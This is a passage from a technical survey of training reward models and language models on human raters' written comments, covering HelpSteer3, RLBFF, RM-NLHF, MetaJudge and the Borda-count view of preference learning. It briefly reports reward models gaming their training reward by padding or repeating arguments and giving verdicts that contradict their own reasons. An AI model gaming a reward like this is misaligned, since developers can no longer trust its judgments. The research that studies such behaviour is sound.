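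Estimates of the extra time or money needed to collect reasons vary widely. The two extra seconds in McDonnell and colleagues' experiment apply to workers who had completed at least 20 tasks. These workers were 8% of the total but supplied about half of the judgments. In an earlier study that Kutlu and colleagues describe, marking the phrases that supported a label doubled the time needed to classify film reviews. *ER-Test* paid 35 cents for a label with an explanation and 25 cents for a label alone.

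Free-form comments probably cost more than excerpts, and their quality is harder to control. A program can check whether an excerpt appears on the page, but it can't easily tell whether a comment is thoughtful. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) looked at explanations in CoS-E, a dataset of common-sense questions. The explanation for 119 of 1,221 questions was "Rivers flow trough [sic] valleys".

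### Reasons made up after the choice

Even a fluent, specific comment may not give the real reason for a rater's choice, because people often can't observe what influenced them. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned its position.

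Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, looked for the same weakness in preference labelling. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. After ten of these choices, participants saw a new page with the response they had supposedly picked and were asked to explain why it was better. On four of the ten pages, the response was actually the one they had rejected. Participants did not object to 91% of these swaps, and the reasons they gave were as long as those for genuine choices and took as long to write.

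One participant compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that linked the name to Venus. The next page showed the other response, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised that response for giving "specific and accurate information".

The swap was easy to miss because the page showed only one response, without showing whether it had been on the left or the right. Participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, so many of the choices were probably close, and people may not remember a choice they barely cared about. Some participants wrote reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests that they remembered it even though they didn't complain. Still, a developer who reads only the comments couldn't find most of the swaps.

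How much harm this does depends on how the developer uses the comment. The remark about the insurance is true whatever the rater's motive for writing it, and anyone can check it and correct the response. A made-up reason does more harm when the developer uses it to learn why the rater chose one response over another. Suppose a rater likes A for its tidy numbered steps but writes that it is more accurate. A model that learns from this comment will be wrong about what the rater valued and about how accurate A is.

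Wu suggests having raters state their criteria before they choose. NVIDIA's guidelines for written feedback do nearly the opposite, requiring every comment to open with a judgment of how helpful the response is.

### Training on revised responses

Checkable remarks are most useful for improving the response itself. A rater comments on a response, and a person or a language model rewrites it to address the comment. The developer then trains the model to produce the rewritten response from the prompt alone. Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues worked on this approach in 2023. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as training on a revision only if it is better than the original.

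This training never uses the comment itself. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges training methods by how much of the feedback they preserve, from those that train on the full text to preference labels, which reduce it to a single number. A revision lies somewhere in between. If an editor deletes the sentence about insurance, the training data contains the corrected answer but no record of the error.

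Revision can also avoid the choice between A and B. In the version where the raters disagree about values, an editor could keep A's numbered steps but make the first one a conversation with the father. The revised response might satisfy all five raters, and a method that only ranks A and B could not produce it.

NVIDIA applied this idea on a large scale in *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which asked more than 7,000 people to comment on 81,642 responses. Three to five raters wrote 50 to 250 words about each response, and a separate group then edited some of the responses to follow the comments. The team left out responses that most raters found perfect, which needed no editing, and those that most found unhelpful, which needed a complete rewrite. The training set contained 14,461 edited responses, with an average of 2.3 comments each.

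Editors didn't always follow the comments. Early in the project, many made the changes they thought were needed instead, and they tended to shorten responses because deleting text is easier than writing it. The team had these tasks redone and kept the bad edits as examples of what to avoid. It also asked editors to summarise their changes and used a language model to discard any comment that the summary didn't address.

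The editors saw comments only from the three raters who agreed most closely on helpfulness, because the team had found that outliers tended to be wrong. Like the filter in NVIDIA's preference data, this one can remove the only comment that points out an error.

The team trained two models on these data, both starting from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. A feedback model learned to write comments like the raters', and an edit model learned to revise a response using such comments. The edit model at first returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the comments described clear faults. Copying worked well in training because human editors also leave most words unchanged. The team fixed the problem with a round of reinforcement learning that used the bad edits and unchanged copies as negative examples.

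To answer a new prompt, a language model writes a draft, the feedback model writes ten comments on it, and the edit model revises the draft using up to three of the comments that suggest some improvement. The table gives the results on difficult prompts (Arena-Hard) and easy ones (AlpacaEval).

| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, draft only | 62.4 | 35.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, with comments and edit | 74.8 | 36.9 |
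| Nemotron-70B, draft only | 85.0 | 57.6 |
| Nemotron-70B, with comments and edit | 87.0 | 62.8 |
| Nemotron-70B, comments and edit, no reinforcement learning | 86.4 | 64.4 |
| Nemotron-70B, edit without comments | 84.5 | 67.4 |

The last two rows compare edit models that learned from the same human edits, one with comments and one without. On difficult prompts, the model with comments scores 1.9 points higher, with error bars of about 1.5 points on each score. On easy prompts, it scores 3 points lower. Wang and colleagues conclude that comments help with hard tasks but not with simple ones. That may be right, but much of what the system learned seems to come from the edits, which skilled people could perhaps have made without reading the comments.

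Generating more drafts and comments and selecting the best result raised the Arena-Hard score to 92.7. In a small check, human judges rated the full system's response better than Nemotron's own draft for 16 prompts, worse for 7 and about the same for 21. A split as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur by chance about one time in eleven.

The team also trained models to give the improved answers directly, using the system's output for about 22,000 prompts. Llama-3.3-70B's score on Arena-Hard rose from 62.4 to 88.8. But Nemotron, a stronger model, had written the drafts, so Llama was also learning to imitate Nemotron. Nemotron's own score rose from 85.0 to 88.4, which better indicates how much editing and selection contributed.

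### Turning comments into yes-or-no principles

Some of NVIDIA's researchers later used the same comments to train a reward model. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out that the most popular reply on some internet forums is the funniest, while on a mathematics forum it is usually the most correct. A label without a reason mixes these standards together. The researchers therefore break each comment down into principles, such as "accuracy of information" or "clarity", and record whether the response satisfies each one.

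DeepSeek-V3, a language model, lists the principles that a rater's comment mentions, with "yes", "no" or "partially" for each. It must also quote the words that support each answer, because the team's first attempts without quotations often produced principles the rater never mentioned. The dissenter's remark about the insurance would become "accuracy of information: no", with "A is wrong about the insurance" as the evidence.

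The team then uses a text-matching program to reject principles whose quotation doesn't plausibly come from the comment, which removes 2.2%. The team also drops "helpfulness", because it is an overall verdict, and the 13.8% of principles marked "partially", because that could mean 10% or 90%. Of the remaining principles, 64.6% are marked "yes" and 35.4% "no".

The strictest filter by far keeps a principle only if every other rater of that response mentioned something close enough in meaning. Since one rater may write "correctness" where another writes "accuracy", the team compares phrases using a model that turns each one into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. This filter reduces 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, and merging those that different raters had in common leaves 33,000.

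Wang and colleagues accept that this discards many correct principles because it also leaves fewer wrong ones. But the filter will discard some kinds of principles more often than others. Raters easily agree that a response is clear, but if only one of them notices a mistake, the filter discards the principle that describes it.

Three volunteers checked 126 of the extracted principles against the original comments. A majority supported the principle and its answer in 88.9% of cases. The volunteers agreed moderately with one another (kappa of 0.447), which suggests that what a comment implies is often debatable.

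The reward model receives a prompt, one response and one principle, and learns to answer "yes" or "no". Its reward is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers:

reward = log P(yes) − log P(no)

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, the reward is log 9, or about 2.2. A reward of zero means the two answers are equally probable, whereas zero has no fixed meaning for Bradley-Terry rewards. The developer can also choose the principle when using the model, such as accuracy for a medical question or clarity for a letter.

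The team compared this model with a Bradley-Terry model trained on preferences between the same responses. RM-Bench and JudgeBench mainly test whether a reward model can recognise the correct response.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Yes or no, trained only on overall helpfulness | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Trained on many principles, always asked about accuracy | 81.9 | 70.9 |
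| Trained on many principles, asked about the one that fits the test category | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| The same, but reasons before answering | 86.2 | 81.4 |

Without any reasoning, the full method beats Bradley-Terry by 5.1 points on RM-Bench and 7.4 on JudgeBench. The model trained only on helpfulness also beats Bradley-Terry, even though it uses only the verdicts from the raters' comments. Training on principles adds another 2 points on RM-Bench and none on JudgeBench when the question at test time is always about accuracy.

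Most of the gain on JudgeBench comes from choosing a principle to suit each category of the test. The Bradley-Terry model receives no such guidance. A developer who knows what matters for a given prompt can also choose a principle to suit it, but someone who needs one overall judgment should expect a smaller improvement.

The team also used its reasoning reward model to train Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. This raised Qwen3-32B's score on the second version of Arena-Hard from 44.0 to 55.6, while training with the Bradley-Terry model raised it to 47.5. On WildBench, a test built from real users' requests, the score rose from 67.6 to 70.3 with the reasoning model and barely changed with the Bradley-Terry model. These differences are large, but the reasoning model both uses principles and reasons before it answers, and the Bradley-Terry model does neither, so the comparison can't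 show how much each contributed.

### Text feedback as a direct training signal

Extracting principles still reduces each comment to a few yes-or-no answers. Song and colleagues instead use the full text of a critique when training the language model. The model answers a prompt, receives a critique and tries again. Ordinary reinforcement learning on such exchanges mainly teaches the model to respond well to criticism, but users want a good first answer. Song and colleagues therefore developed two ways to use critiques to improve the first answer.

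In self-distillation, the model learns to give its revised answer straight away. Training raises or lowers the probability of that answer given only the original prompt, in proportion to

advantage = reward of the revised answer − average reward of the first answers

Suppose two of eight first answers are correct, so their average reward is 0.25, and the critiques then lead to eight correct revisions. Subtracting 0.25 from each revision's reward of 1 gives an advantage of 0.75, so the model learns from all eight. The more usual method subtracts the average reward of the revisions themselves, which is also 1. Every advantage would then be 0, and the model would learn nothing from the revisions when the critiques had worked best.

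The other method, feedback modelling, trains the language model to predict the critique of its own answer. It adds this loss to ordinary reinforcement learning:

loss = −log P(critique | prompt, answer)

A model can learn from the critique even when every answer is wrong and the rewards are all zero. If it can predict which faults a critic would object to, it may also avoid them, or criticise and revise its own answers after training.

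The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with both methods and compared its first answers, written without any critique, with those of a model trained on rewards alone.

| Test | Before training | Rewards only | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves), % correct | 5.8 | 37.3 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Mathematics (MATH500), % correct | 37.6 | 52.6 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
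| Story writing (LitBench), score out of 10 | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| General writing (WritingBench), score out of 10 | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains are very large on the logic puzzles and modest in mathematics, where the test problems differ more from the training problems. To check whether the content of the critiques mattered, the researchers replaced them with a sentence that only stated whether the answer was correct, and self-distillation worked much less well. This is better evidence for the value of written critiques than the HelpSteer3 comparison, because the model gets the same chance to revise in both conditions.

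But Qwen3-235B, not a human, wrote these critiques. It is almost 30 times the size of the model being trained, so some of the improvement may reflect knowledge passed from the larger model to the smaller one. Language models also graded the writing. The results show that a model can learn more from detailed text than from a reward, but they don't show that ordinary raters' comments are good enough to have this effect.

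Human comments are also hard to fit into this kind of training. The model keeps producing new answers that each need a critique, but a dataset such as HelpSteer3 has comments only on older answers. A developer could train a critic on the human comments and let it criticise the new answers, much as NVIDIA's feedback model does. The human comments would then influence the training indirectly, and the critic's mistakes would affect it too.

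*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also uses written critiques to train models, warns that training may reinforce a critic's biases. Tayal and colleagues add that self-correction gets worse when the critic and the model it corrects have the same blind spots. If the critic also misses the false claim that car insurance lapses at 80, the claim would stay in every revision, and the model would learn to repeat it.

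## Training reward models on the reasons themselves

Raters' comments can also train the reward model itself. A generative reward model writes an assessment of two responses before it names the better one, so it can learn the raters' reasons as well as their verdicts. In 2024, NVIDIA researchers found that learning the reasons made such a model less accurate. Two studies from 2026 found that it made models more accurate, but they used the reasons differently.

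### Copying the raters' comments

Wang and colleagues ran the 2024 experiment on the raters' explanations in HelpSteer2-Preference. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to read a prompt and two responses, write a rater's comment and finish with a statement such as "Response 2 is better". They called the result a Pairwise Justifier. Its loss is the usual one for teaching a language model to reproduce a text, which here has two parts:

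loss = −log P(comment | prompt, responses) − log P(verdict | prompt, responses, comment)

About 85% of the comments opened with the verdict. Before training, the team moved it to the end so that a program could find it and the model would write its reasons first. The team also dropped the 7.6% of comments that never stated a verdict.

The table gives accuracy on RewardBench and its four categories. The full version used up to three raters' comments per pair. It also included a copy of each pair with the responses swapped, so that the model would not learn to favour a response because of its position.

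| What the model learned to write | Overall | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Llama before training) | 84.0 | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| Comment and verdict | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| The same, one comment per pair | 86.1 | 96.1 | 71.7 | 89.5 | 87.2 |
| The same, no swapped copies | 86.8 | 95.8 | 76.1 | 89.5 | 86.0 |
| Verdict sentence only | 88.4 | 96.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 85.3 |
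| Number of the better response only | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |

The model that learned only to answer "1" or "2" did best. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can work out for itself why one response is better, and that this is more effective than relying on a human explanation. They warn that their dataset was small and covered only general topics, and that raters could write whatever they liked. Every version scored below the team's models that score each response separately. The team suspects that judging two responses at once is harder.

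Learning the comments lowered the overall score, but on difficult chat, the category closest to the training data, the model that learned them scored 2 points higher than the one that learned only the number. Nearly four fifths of the overall gap comes from the reasoning category, mathematics and code, where learning to copy comments left the model slightly worse than before any training.

The comments themselves may explain this. A rater who runs a program and sees it crash may write only that Response 1 doesn't work. The comment leaves out how the rater found the fault, so a model that imitates it learns to assert faults without checking for them. The comments also average about 100 words, while the verdict is a single digit, so most of the training goes into predicting how raters phrase things.

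### Reasons written by a language model

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, got a better result from reasons that no human wrote. For each preference pair, they told a small language model which response was preferred and asked it to explain why. They then trained a language model directly with DPO, adding a term for the explanation:

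loss = DPO loss − γ log π(rationale | prompt, chosen response preferred to rejected one)

The weight γ was 2 in the main experiments. The model learns to explain a preference it is given, so unlike the Pairwise Justifier, it never has to use the rationale to reach a verdict.

GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with those of the same model before preference training. On the Orca dataset, plain DPO levelled off at a win rate of about 60% after 9,000 pairs. Training with rationales reached 60% after 3,000 pairs and later passed 66%. It also beat plain DPO in more than 60% of direct comparisons on both Orca and UltraFeedback.

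Much of this gain may reflect a preference for short answers. GPT-4o was instructed to pick the response that was more "helpful, harmless, and concise", and on Orca the model trained with rationales wrote 364 characters on average, against 2,021 for plain DPO. The machine rationales often praised brevity, so the model may mainly have learned to be brief. But on AlpacaEval, which corrects for length, the models trained with rationales still did better, with answers of almost exactly the same length. The gain also depends on the model. For Zephyr-7B, detailed rationales brought no improvement over plain DPO at any setting of γ.

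Just and colleagues also trained models on deliberately bad rationales. A model trained on rationales shuffled between pairs won less than 1% of comparisons with the model trained on the correct ones, and a model trained on reversed rationales won 10%. Bad rationales evidently do great damage, but measuring how much good ones help requires a comparison with plain DPO.

The paper includes a theoretical argument for why rationales reduce the amount of data needed. It gives an upper limit on how much worse a model does on new pairs than on its training pairs. The limit is proportional to √(I/n), where n is the number of pairs and I is the amount of information about the training data that the model absorbs, so halving I lowers the limit as much as doubling n. A rationale lowers I as long as the model needs little else from the responses once it has the rationale, and the rationale contains little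 that the verdict doesn't already imply.

The second condition is a problem for anyone who wants to use raters' comments. A comment such as "A is wrong about the insurance" is valuable because nobody could guess it from the verdict. The argument fits stock reasons such as "clearer and more concise", and in the experiments general rationales like these trained the model faster than detailed ones.

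A language model that has already been given the verdict also can't add information about what people wanted. These results show that extra text can make preference training more efficient, but they are weak evidence that real raters' reasons would improve a reward model.

### Rewarding the judge for finding the raters' reasons

The 2026 studies let the reward model reason in its own words and then check whether its reasons match the raters'. The first is by a different group of Wang and colleagues, at Alibaba. They had found that correct verdicts often come with critiques that don't match the raters' reasons, and that this was true of 26% of correct verdicts even for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training a judge on verdicts alone therefore rewards many bad critiques. On mathematics problems, by contrast, correct answers almost never came with faulty reasoning, because few wrong arguments end in the right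 number.

Their method, RM-NLHF (reward modelling from natural language human feedback), rewards the critique too. A smaller language model, GPT-5-mini, compares it with the raters' comments. It counts only core arguments, those strong enough to decide the choice on their own, and treats two arguments as a match only if they make the same point about the same response. The score is an F1 measure, which falls both when the critique misses the raters' arguments and when it adds others:

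F1 = 2 × matches / (raters' core arguments + model's core arguments)

If the raters identified a fatal error, such as a serious factual mistake, the reference includes only that error. For example, if the reference is a comment about the false claim that car insurance lapses at 80, a critique that names this error and one other core argument scores 2 / (1 + 2), or 0.67. With two other core arguments, it scores 0.5. A critique that prefers B only for being plainer scores 0.

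The critique counts as good if its F1 is above 0.5, so the one with two extra arguments just fails. The reward for the whole judgment is then

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right and the critique is not good
- 1 + λ if both are right, where λ is a weight between 0 and 1.

The training algorithm has the model judge the same pair eight times and makes the judgments with above-average rewards more likely. If all eight verdicts are right but only three critiques are good, rewarding verdicts alone gives every judgment the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. The extra λ for a good critique puts those three judgments above average.

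A critique gets no reward when the verdict is wrong, because the team had found that wrong verdicts almost always came with bad critiques. Without this rule, accuracy was lower and critique quality stopped improving later in training. The model also learned to exploit the reward. When the team rewarded it only for covering the raters' arguments, it listed far too many of its own. When the reward was F1, it eventually repeated the same point, so the team now instructs GPT-5-mini to give repetitive critiques a score of zero.

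### Data without comments

Most preference datasets have no human comments. RM-NLHF trained on 164,062 pairs, but only the 36,255 from HelpSteer3 had comments. For the rest, the team trained a second model, MetaRM, which takes a pair and a critique and predicts the reward the critique would have received if it had been compared with human comments. On pairs without comments, a correct verdict gets a reward of 1 plus any bonus MetaRM predicts.

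The critiques change as the reward model learns, and a fixed MetaRM became steadily less accurate. The team therefore updated the MetaRM at every step, using fresh critiques of the pairs that had comments. In a trial that hid half of HelpSteer3's comments, this version did about as well as training with all of them. Rewarding critiques only where comments existed, with no MetaRM, did much worse. It was less accurate than ignoring the comments, perhaps because a good judgment then received a higher reward on some pairs than on others.

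The table compares two 7-billion-parameter models that differ only in whether training rewarded the critique. The last two rows show how often the reward model picked a correct answer from eight candidates.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and critique |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 validation pairs | 71.3 | 73.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | 54.4 | 57.6 |
| Average of seven tests | 61.6 | 63.4 |
| Choosing among eight maths answers (MATH500) | 66.0 | 67.6 |
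| Choosing among eight programs (HumanEval+) | 75.0 | 86.0 |

The paper gives the second average as 64.8, but the seven scores behind it average 63.4, so the gain is just under 2 points instead of more than 3. Accuracy still rose on all seven tests. A 32-billion-parameter version averaged 73.0, against 70.4 for the best rival built on the same base model, but that rival was trained on different data.

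The result for programs is more impressive. Programs are scored by whether they pass their tests, so no judge's taste affects the score. Without any selection, 77.1% of programs passed. Selecting programs with the model trained on verdicts alone slightly lowered that rate, while selecting with the model trained on critiques raised it by 9 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues also used each reward model to train a language model. Four other language models judged the answers on the second version of Arena-Hard. On average, answers from the model trained with RM-NLHF won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%. They were also shorter, so the judges weren't just rewarding length.

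However, training a reward model to write critiques doesn't necessarily make it better. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, which outputs only a score, averaged 68.7 on the same seven tests. It was built on a different language model and trained on different data, but a developer who needs a small reward model may still do better with a score-only model.

### Matching the reasons one by one

A month later, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by members of Alibaba's Qwen team, proposed a stricter comparison. Its measure, Rationale Consistency, is the share of the raters' reasons that the model also gives.

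In their procedure, MetaJudge, GPT-5 first splits the raters' comments into atomic reasons, each making one specific point. It leaves out vague remarks, repetition and points on which the raters contradict one another. The model under test then lists its five most important reasons and gives its verdict. Another language model compares the two lists and scores each match from 0 to 1. Each of the tested model's reasons can match only one of the raters' reasons, so a broad remark such as "B follows the instructions better" can't earn credit more than once.

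One of the paper's examples starts from a clumsy request for adverts: "Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress. count limit 100". The raters preferred Response B, and their comments yield four reasons:

1. A never mentions the product's name, Tips.
2. A uses hashtags, which don't suit adverts.
3. A's adverts are longer than 100 characters.
4. B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

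The OpenAI models o3 and o3-mini both chose B. The larger model, o3, gave three of the four reasons, namely that A broke the limit, that A omitted the name, and that B dropped the "in advance" wording. Its consistency is therefore 75%. The reasons given by the smaller o3-mini were B's emoji, its clear labels and its heading, which stated that the adverts were under 100 characters. None of these matched the four reasons, so its consistency is 0%. Outcome accuracy, which measures only the verdict, is 100% for both models.

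The same difference appears across 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, where the two models were about equally accurate but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested, all available by early 2026, reached a consistency of only about 0.4.

The paper calls this pattern "deceptive alignment", meaning only that a reward model gives the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the phrase usually refers to a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. The experiments don't examine any intention to deceive.

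To train a reward model, Wang and colleagues multiply two numbers:

reward = average precision × (1 if the verdict is right, 0 if it is wrong)

Average precision measures how many of the raters' reasons the model found and how near the top of its list they came. At each matched reason, it takes the share of the list so far that matched, then adds these shares and divides by the number of reasons the raters gave. If o3's three matches with the raters' four reasons come first in its list, the result is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/3) / 4, or 0.75. If two unmatched reasons come before them, it is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4, or 0.36.

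The multiplication makes this reward harsher than RM-NLHF's. A judgment like o3-mini's earns 0, as if it had picked the wrong response, while RM-NLHF would still give it 1 for the verdict. Both parts of the reward are necessary; when the team rewarded only the reasons, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted the reasons it had listed.

The team trained two Qwen3 models, with 14 and 30 billion parameters, on HelpSteer3 and compared each with a version trained only on verdicts.

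| | Before training | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, 14B | | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| RM-Bench, 30B | | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| JudgeBench, 14B | | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| JudgeBench, 30B | | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| Consistency on HelpSteer3, % | 25.1 | 21.1 | 37.2 |
| Consistency on creative writing, % | 23.9 | 16.8 | 25.3 |
| Arena-Hard v2, difficult prompts | 12.6 | 19.1 | 21.2 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 41.1 | 62.0 | 69.1 |

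The Arena-Hard rows show how well a language model did after training with each 30B reward model. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so the gains there amount to 32 and 22 pairs. Those gains are still large, given that only the reward changed. The best model scores about the same as NVIDIA's RLBFF model, which learns from yes-or-no principles instead of lists of reasons.

Training on verdicts alone made the model's reasons worse, although its verdicts were about as accurate during training as with the combined reward. The model shifted towards statements that are easy to write. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% before training to 62% after, which suggests that the model picked a winner first and then wrote something positive about it.

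In creative writing, the consistency of the reasons rose only from 23.9% to 25.3%, so training on HelpSteer3's comments mostly prevented a decline. Yet creative writing had the larger gain on Arena-Hard, at 7 points, while the 2-point gain on difficult prompts is within the margin of error. The team attributes the larger gain to requirements that creative prompts often include, such as a word limit or a compulsory element, because a reward model that checks for these is harder to fool.

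### Why the later studies found a gain

The most obvious difference is that the Pairwise Justifier was trained to reproduce the raters' wording, while the 2026 models were rewarded only for ending up with the right points. They could first generate thousands of words of reasoning in any way that worked. That would remove the problem with code and mathematics, because a model can trace through a program before stating that it fails.

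The comparisons also differ. In 2024, the comparison was between copying a comment and answering at once. In 2026, both models in each comparison reasoned at length, but only one was rewarded for its reasons. The results are therefore compatible. Writing a short human-style comment may be worse than writing nothing, while reasoning towards the raters' points is better than reasoning towards the verdict alone.

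More data could explain part of the change. HelpSteer3 has more than five times as many training pairs as the 2024 dataset, and a third of them involve code, science or engineering. The Qwen team reports substantial gains on code and attributes them partly to HelpSteer3's code comments. The Pairwise Justifier had few such comments to train on, and it fell furthest behind the verdict-only model on code and mathematics.

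The starting model's skill at judging probably matters less. RM-NLHF's smaller model averaged only 52.1 on the seven tests before training, so the method doesn't need to start with a strong judge. But that model and Qwen3 had both already been trained to reason at length, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had not. A model without that training might gain much less from a reward for good reasons.

Copying seems the most likely cause of the 2024 failure, since it explains why the loss was concentrated in reasoning. The evidence is circumstantial, though, because neither 2026 study included a model that copied. A proper test would train the same model on HelpSteer3's comments with each method. Both studies also come from Alibaba and use the same comments, so the second only partly confirms the first.

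The raters' particular reasons may also matter less than the habit of being specific. A reward for naming any concrete fault might teach a model to check its claims. Shuffling the raters' reasons between pairs, as Just and colleagues did with machine-generated rationales, would show how much the content contributes, but neither study reports such a test.

### When the raters' list is incomplete

Both methods treat the raters' comments as the standard, but a reason that no rater mentioned may still be correct. HelpSteer3's guidelines asked for only one or two sentences per comparison, so raters must have left out a lot, and a model may identify a mistake that all of them missed.

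The advert example shows how this can go wrong. The request says "count limit 100" without specifying characters or words. The raters' list treats it as a character limit. A's four adverts contain about 65 words in total, so a model that read the limit as 100 words would correctly find that A kept to it, but would lose credit for missing the third reason. The paper itself calls the limit a word count when discussing the example.

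RM-NLHF provides some evidence on this problem from 49 critiques labelled by hand as correct or incorrect. It tested which automatic measure best predicted those labels. When Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the arguments, the share of the raters' arguments that a critique covered predicted the label correctly for 46 critiques. The share of the critique's own arguments that the raters had also made did so for 39. GPT-5-mini showed the same pattern, with 40 and 36, while for the weaker GPT-4o-mini the two measures were almost equal. An extra argument is therefore a less reliable sign of a bad critique than a missing one.

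RM-NLHF penalises extra arguments anyway, because without a penalty the model padded its critiques. The Qwen team's reward is more lenient, because an unmatched reason lowers the score only if it comes before a matched one. A model can therefore add a fault that only it noticed at the end of the list. Putting that fault first would lower the score, even if it were the most serious one in either response.

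MetaJudge is also biased towards faults. For HelpSteer3, GPT-5 was instructed to keep only faults, so a reason such as "B is funnier" is left out of the list. Training on these lists cut one-sided praise from 62% of the model's reasons to almost none. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of truly comparative reasoning, but praise can't earn a reward, so the model would have stopped praising whether or not it compared the responses more carefully. The separate creative-writing lists include strengths, which may be one reason consistency rose so little on creative writing.

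### Relying on a model to do the matching

Both methods also depend on a language model to decide whether two reasons are the same. GPT-5-mini, using the F1 measure that RM-NLHF adopted, agreed with the hand labels in 42 of the 49 cases, or 86%. With so few cases, its true accuracy could be from about 73% to 93%. RM-NLHF also chose the measure by comparing several on these same cases, which biases the 86% slightly upward. If 86% is accurate, about one critique in seven gets the wrong reward.

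The same 49 cases provide some of the clearest evidence that raters' comments contain information a model lacks. Without the comments, GPT-5-mini was right about whether a critique was correct in 24 cases, no better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in 36 cases without the comments and 45 with them. The sample is small, but the comments made a large difference to both models.

For MetaJudge, the Qwen team tested whether the choice of matching model affects the scores, and two quite different models gave almost identical results (R² = 0.983). A developer can therefore use a cheap model, but two models can agree with each other and still differ from people. The team did check how GPT-5 split up the comments and found that 93 sampled lists were faithful to the originals. However, GPT-5 was allowed to fill in details where a rater had been vague, so some of the precision the reward model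 learns may come from GPT-5.

Neither MetaJudge nor RM-NLHF can recover a comment that an earlier filter has removed. In the example of the father who perhaps should stop driving, HelpSteer3's filter would keep only the three raters who praised A as clear and practical. MetaJudge would discard their praise, leaving an empty list, while RM-NLHF would reward a model for repeating it.

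## The case against combining all raters into one reward

The methods described so far give each response a single reward, however many people judged it. When raters disagree, training still has to combine their judgments somehow, and developers seldom choose how. Critics object that the rule for combining them is hidden and that the resulting reward doesn't show that people disagreed.

In the example of the father who may need to stop driving, response A wins by majority vote and response B wins by average score. A developer who sees only one of these results won't know that the raters were split.

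### Disagreement and indifference

Suppose ten raters compare two responses. Five find the first much better and give +3, and the other five find the second much better and give −3. The votes are tied, so the Bradley-Terry model fits a reward gap of zero, and the mean score is also zero. Ten other raters compare two responses to a different prompt and see no real difference. If the scale has no midpoint, about half will give +1 and half −1, and the reward gap is zero again.

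With a gap of zero, training leaves the starting model's odds between the two responses unchanged. This is harmless for the second prompt, but for the first, half the users may strongly dislike whichever response the model favours. The developer could see this split in the individual scores, where one group gave only 3s and the other only 1s, but not in the averaged reward.

Differences between raters matter to anyone who cares about more than the average. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* compares a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but a developer who wants to avoid leaving anyone badly off would choose the first. One comparison per rater isn't enough to support that choice, because populations that value the responses differently can produce the same votes.

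### Reward learning as a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's judgment but is not an input to the reward model. One example is the rater's identity. If a developer mixes comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harm, the instruction the rater was following is another.

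Under hidden context, Bradley-Terry training provably ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. The Borda count of a response is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another response.

Adding a third response to the driving example shows how this differs from a majority vote. Response C gives the same advice as B in clumsier words. The three raters who favour A rank the responses A, B, C, and the two dissenters rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each response wins.

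| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

A beats both B and C by three votes to two, but B has the highest Borda count because all five raters prefer it to C. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all three pairs gives B a reward about 0.3 higher than A's. Fitting it to A and B alone gives A a reward 0.41 higher than B's, so adding C reverses their order even though no rater has changed their preference between them.

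When the loss is at its minimum, each response's average predicted chance of winning must equal its actual average. A higher reward always means a higher predicted average, so the rewards must be in the same order as the Borda counts.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn at random and a reward model that can give each response any score. Many datasets have only two responses per prompt, in which case the Borda count agrees with the majority. The difference between the two matters more when raters rank several responses, as they did for InstructGPT, or when the reward model generalises from one prompt to another.

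A developer can also change the rule by accident. Many developers reduce each pair's votes to the majority winner before training, and training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head votes they win. A wins two, B one and C none, so A ranks first again.

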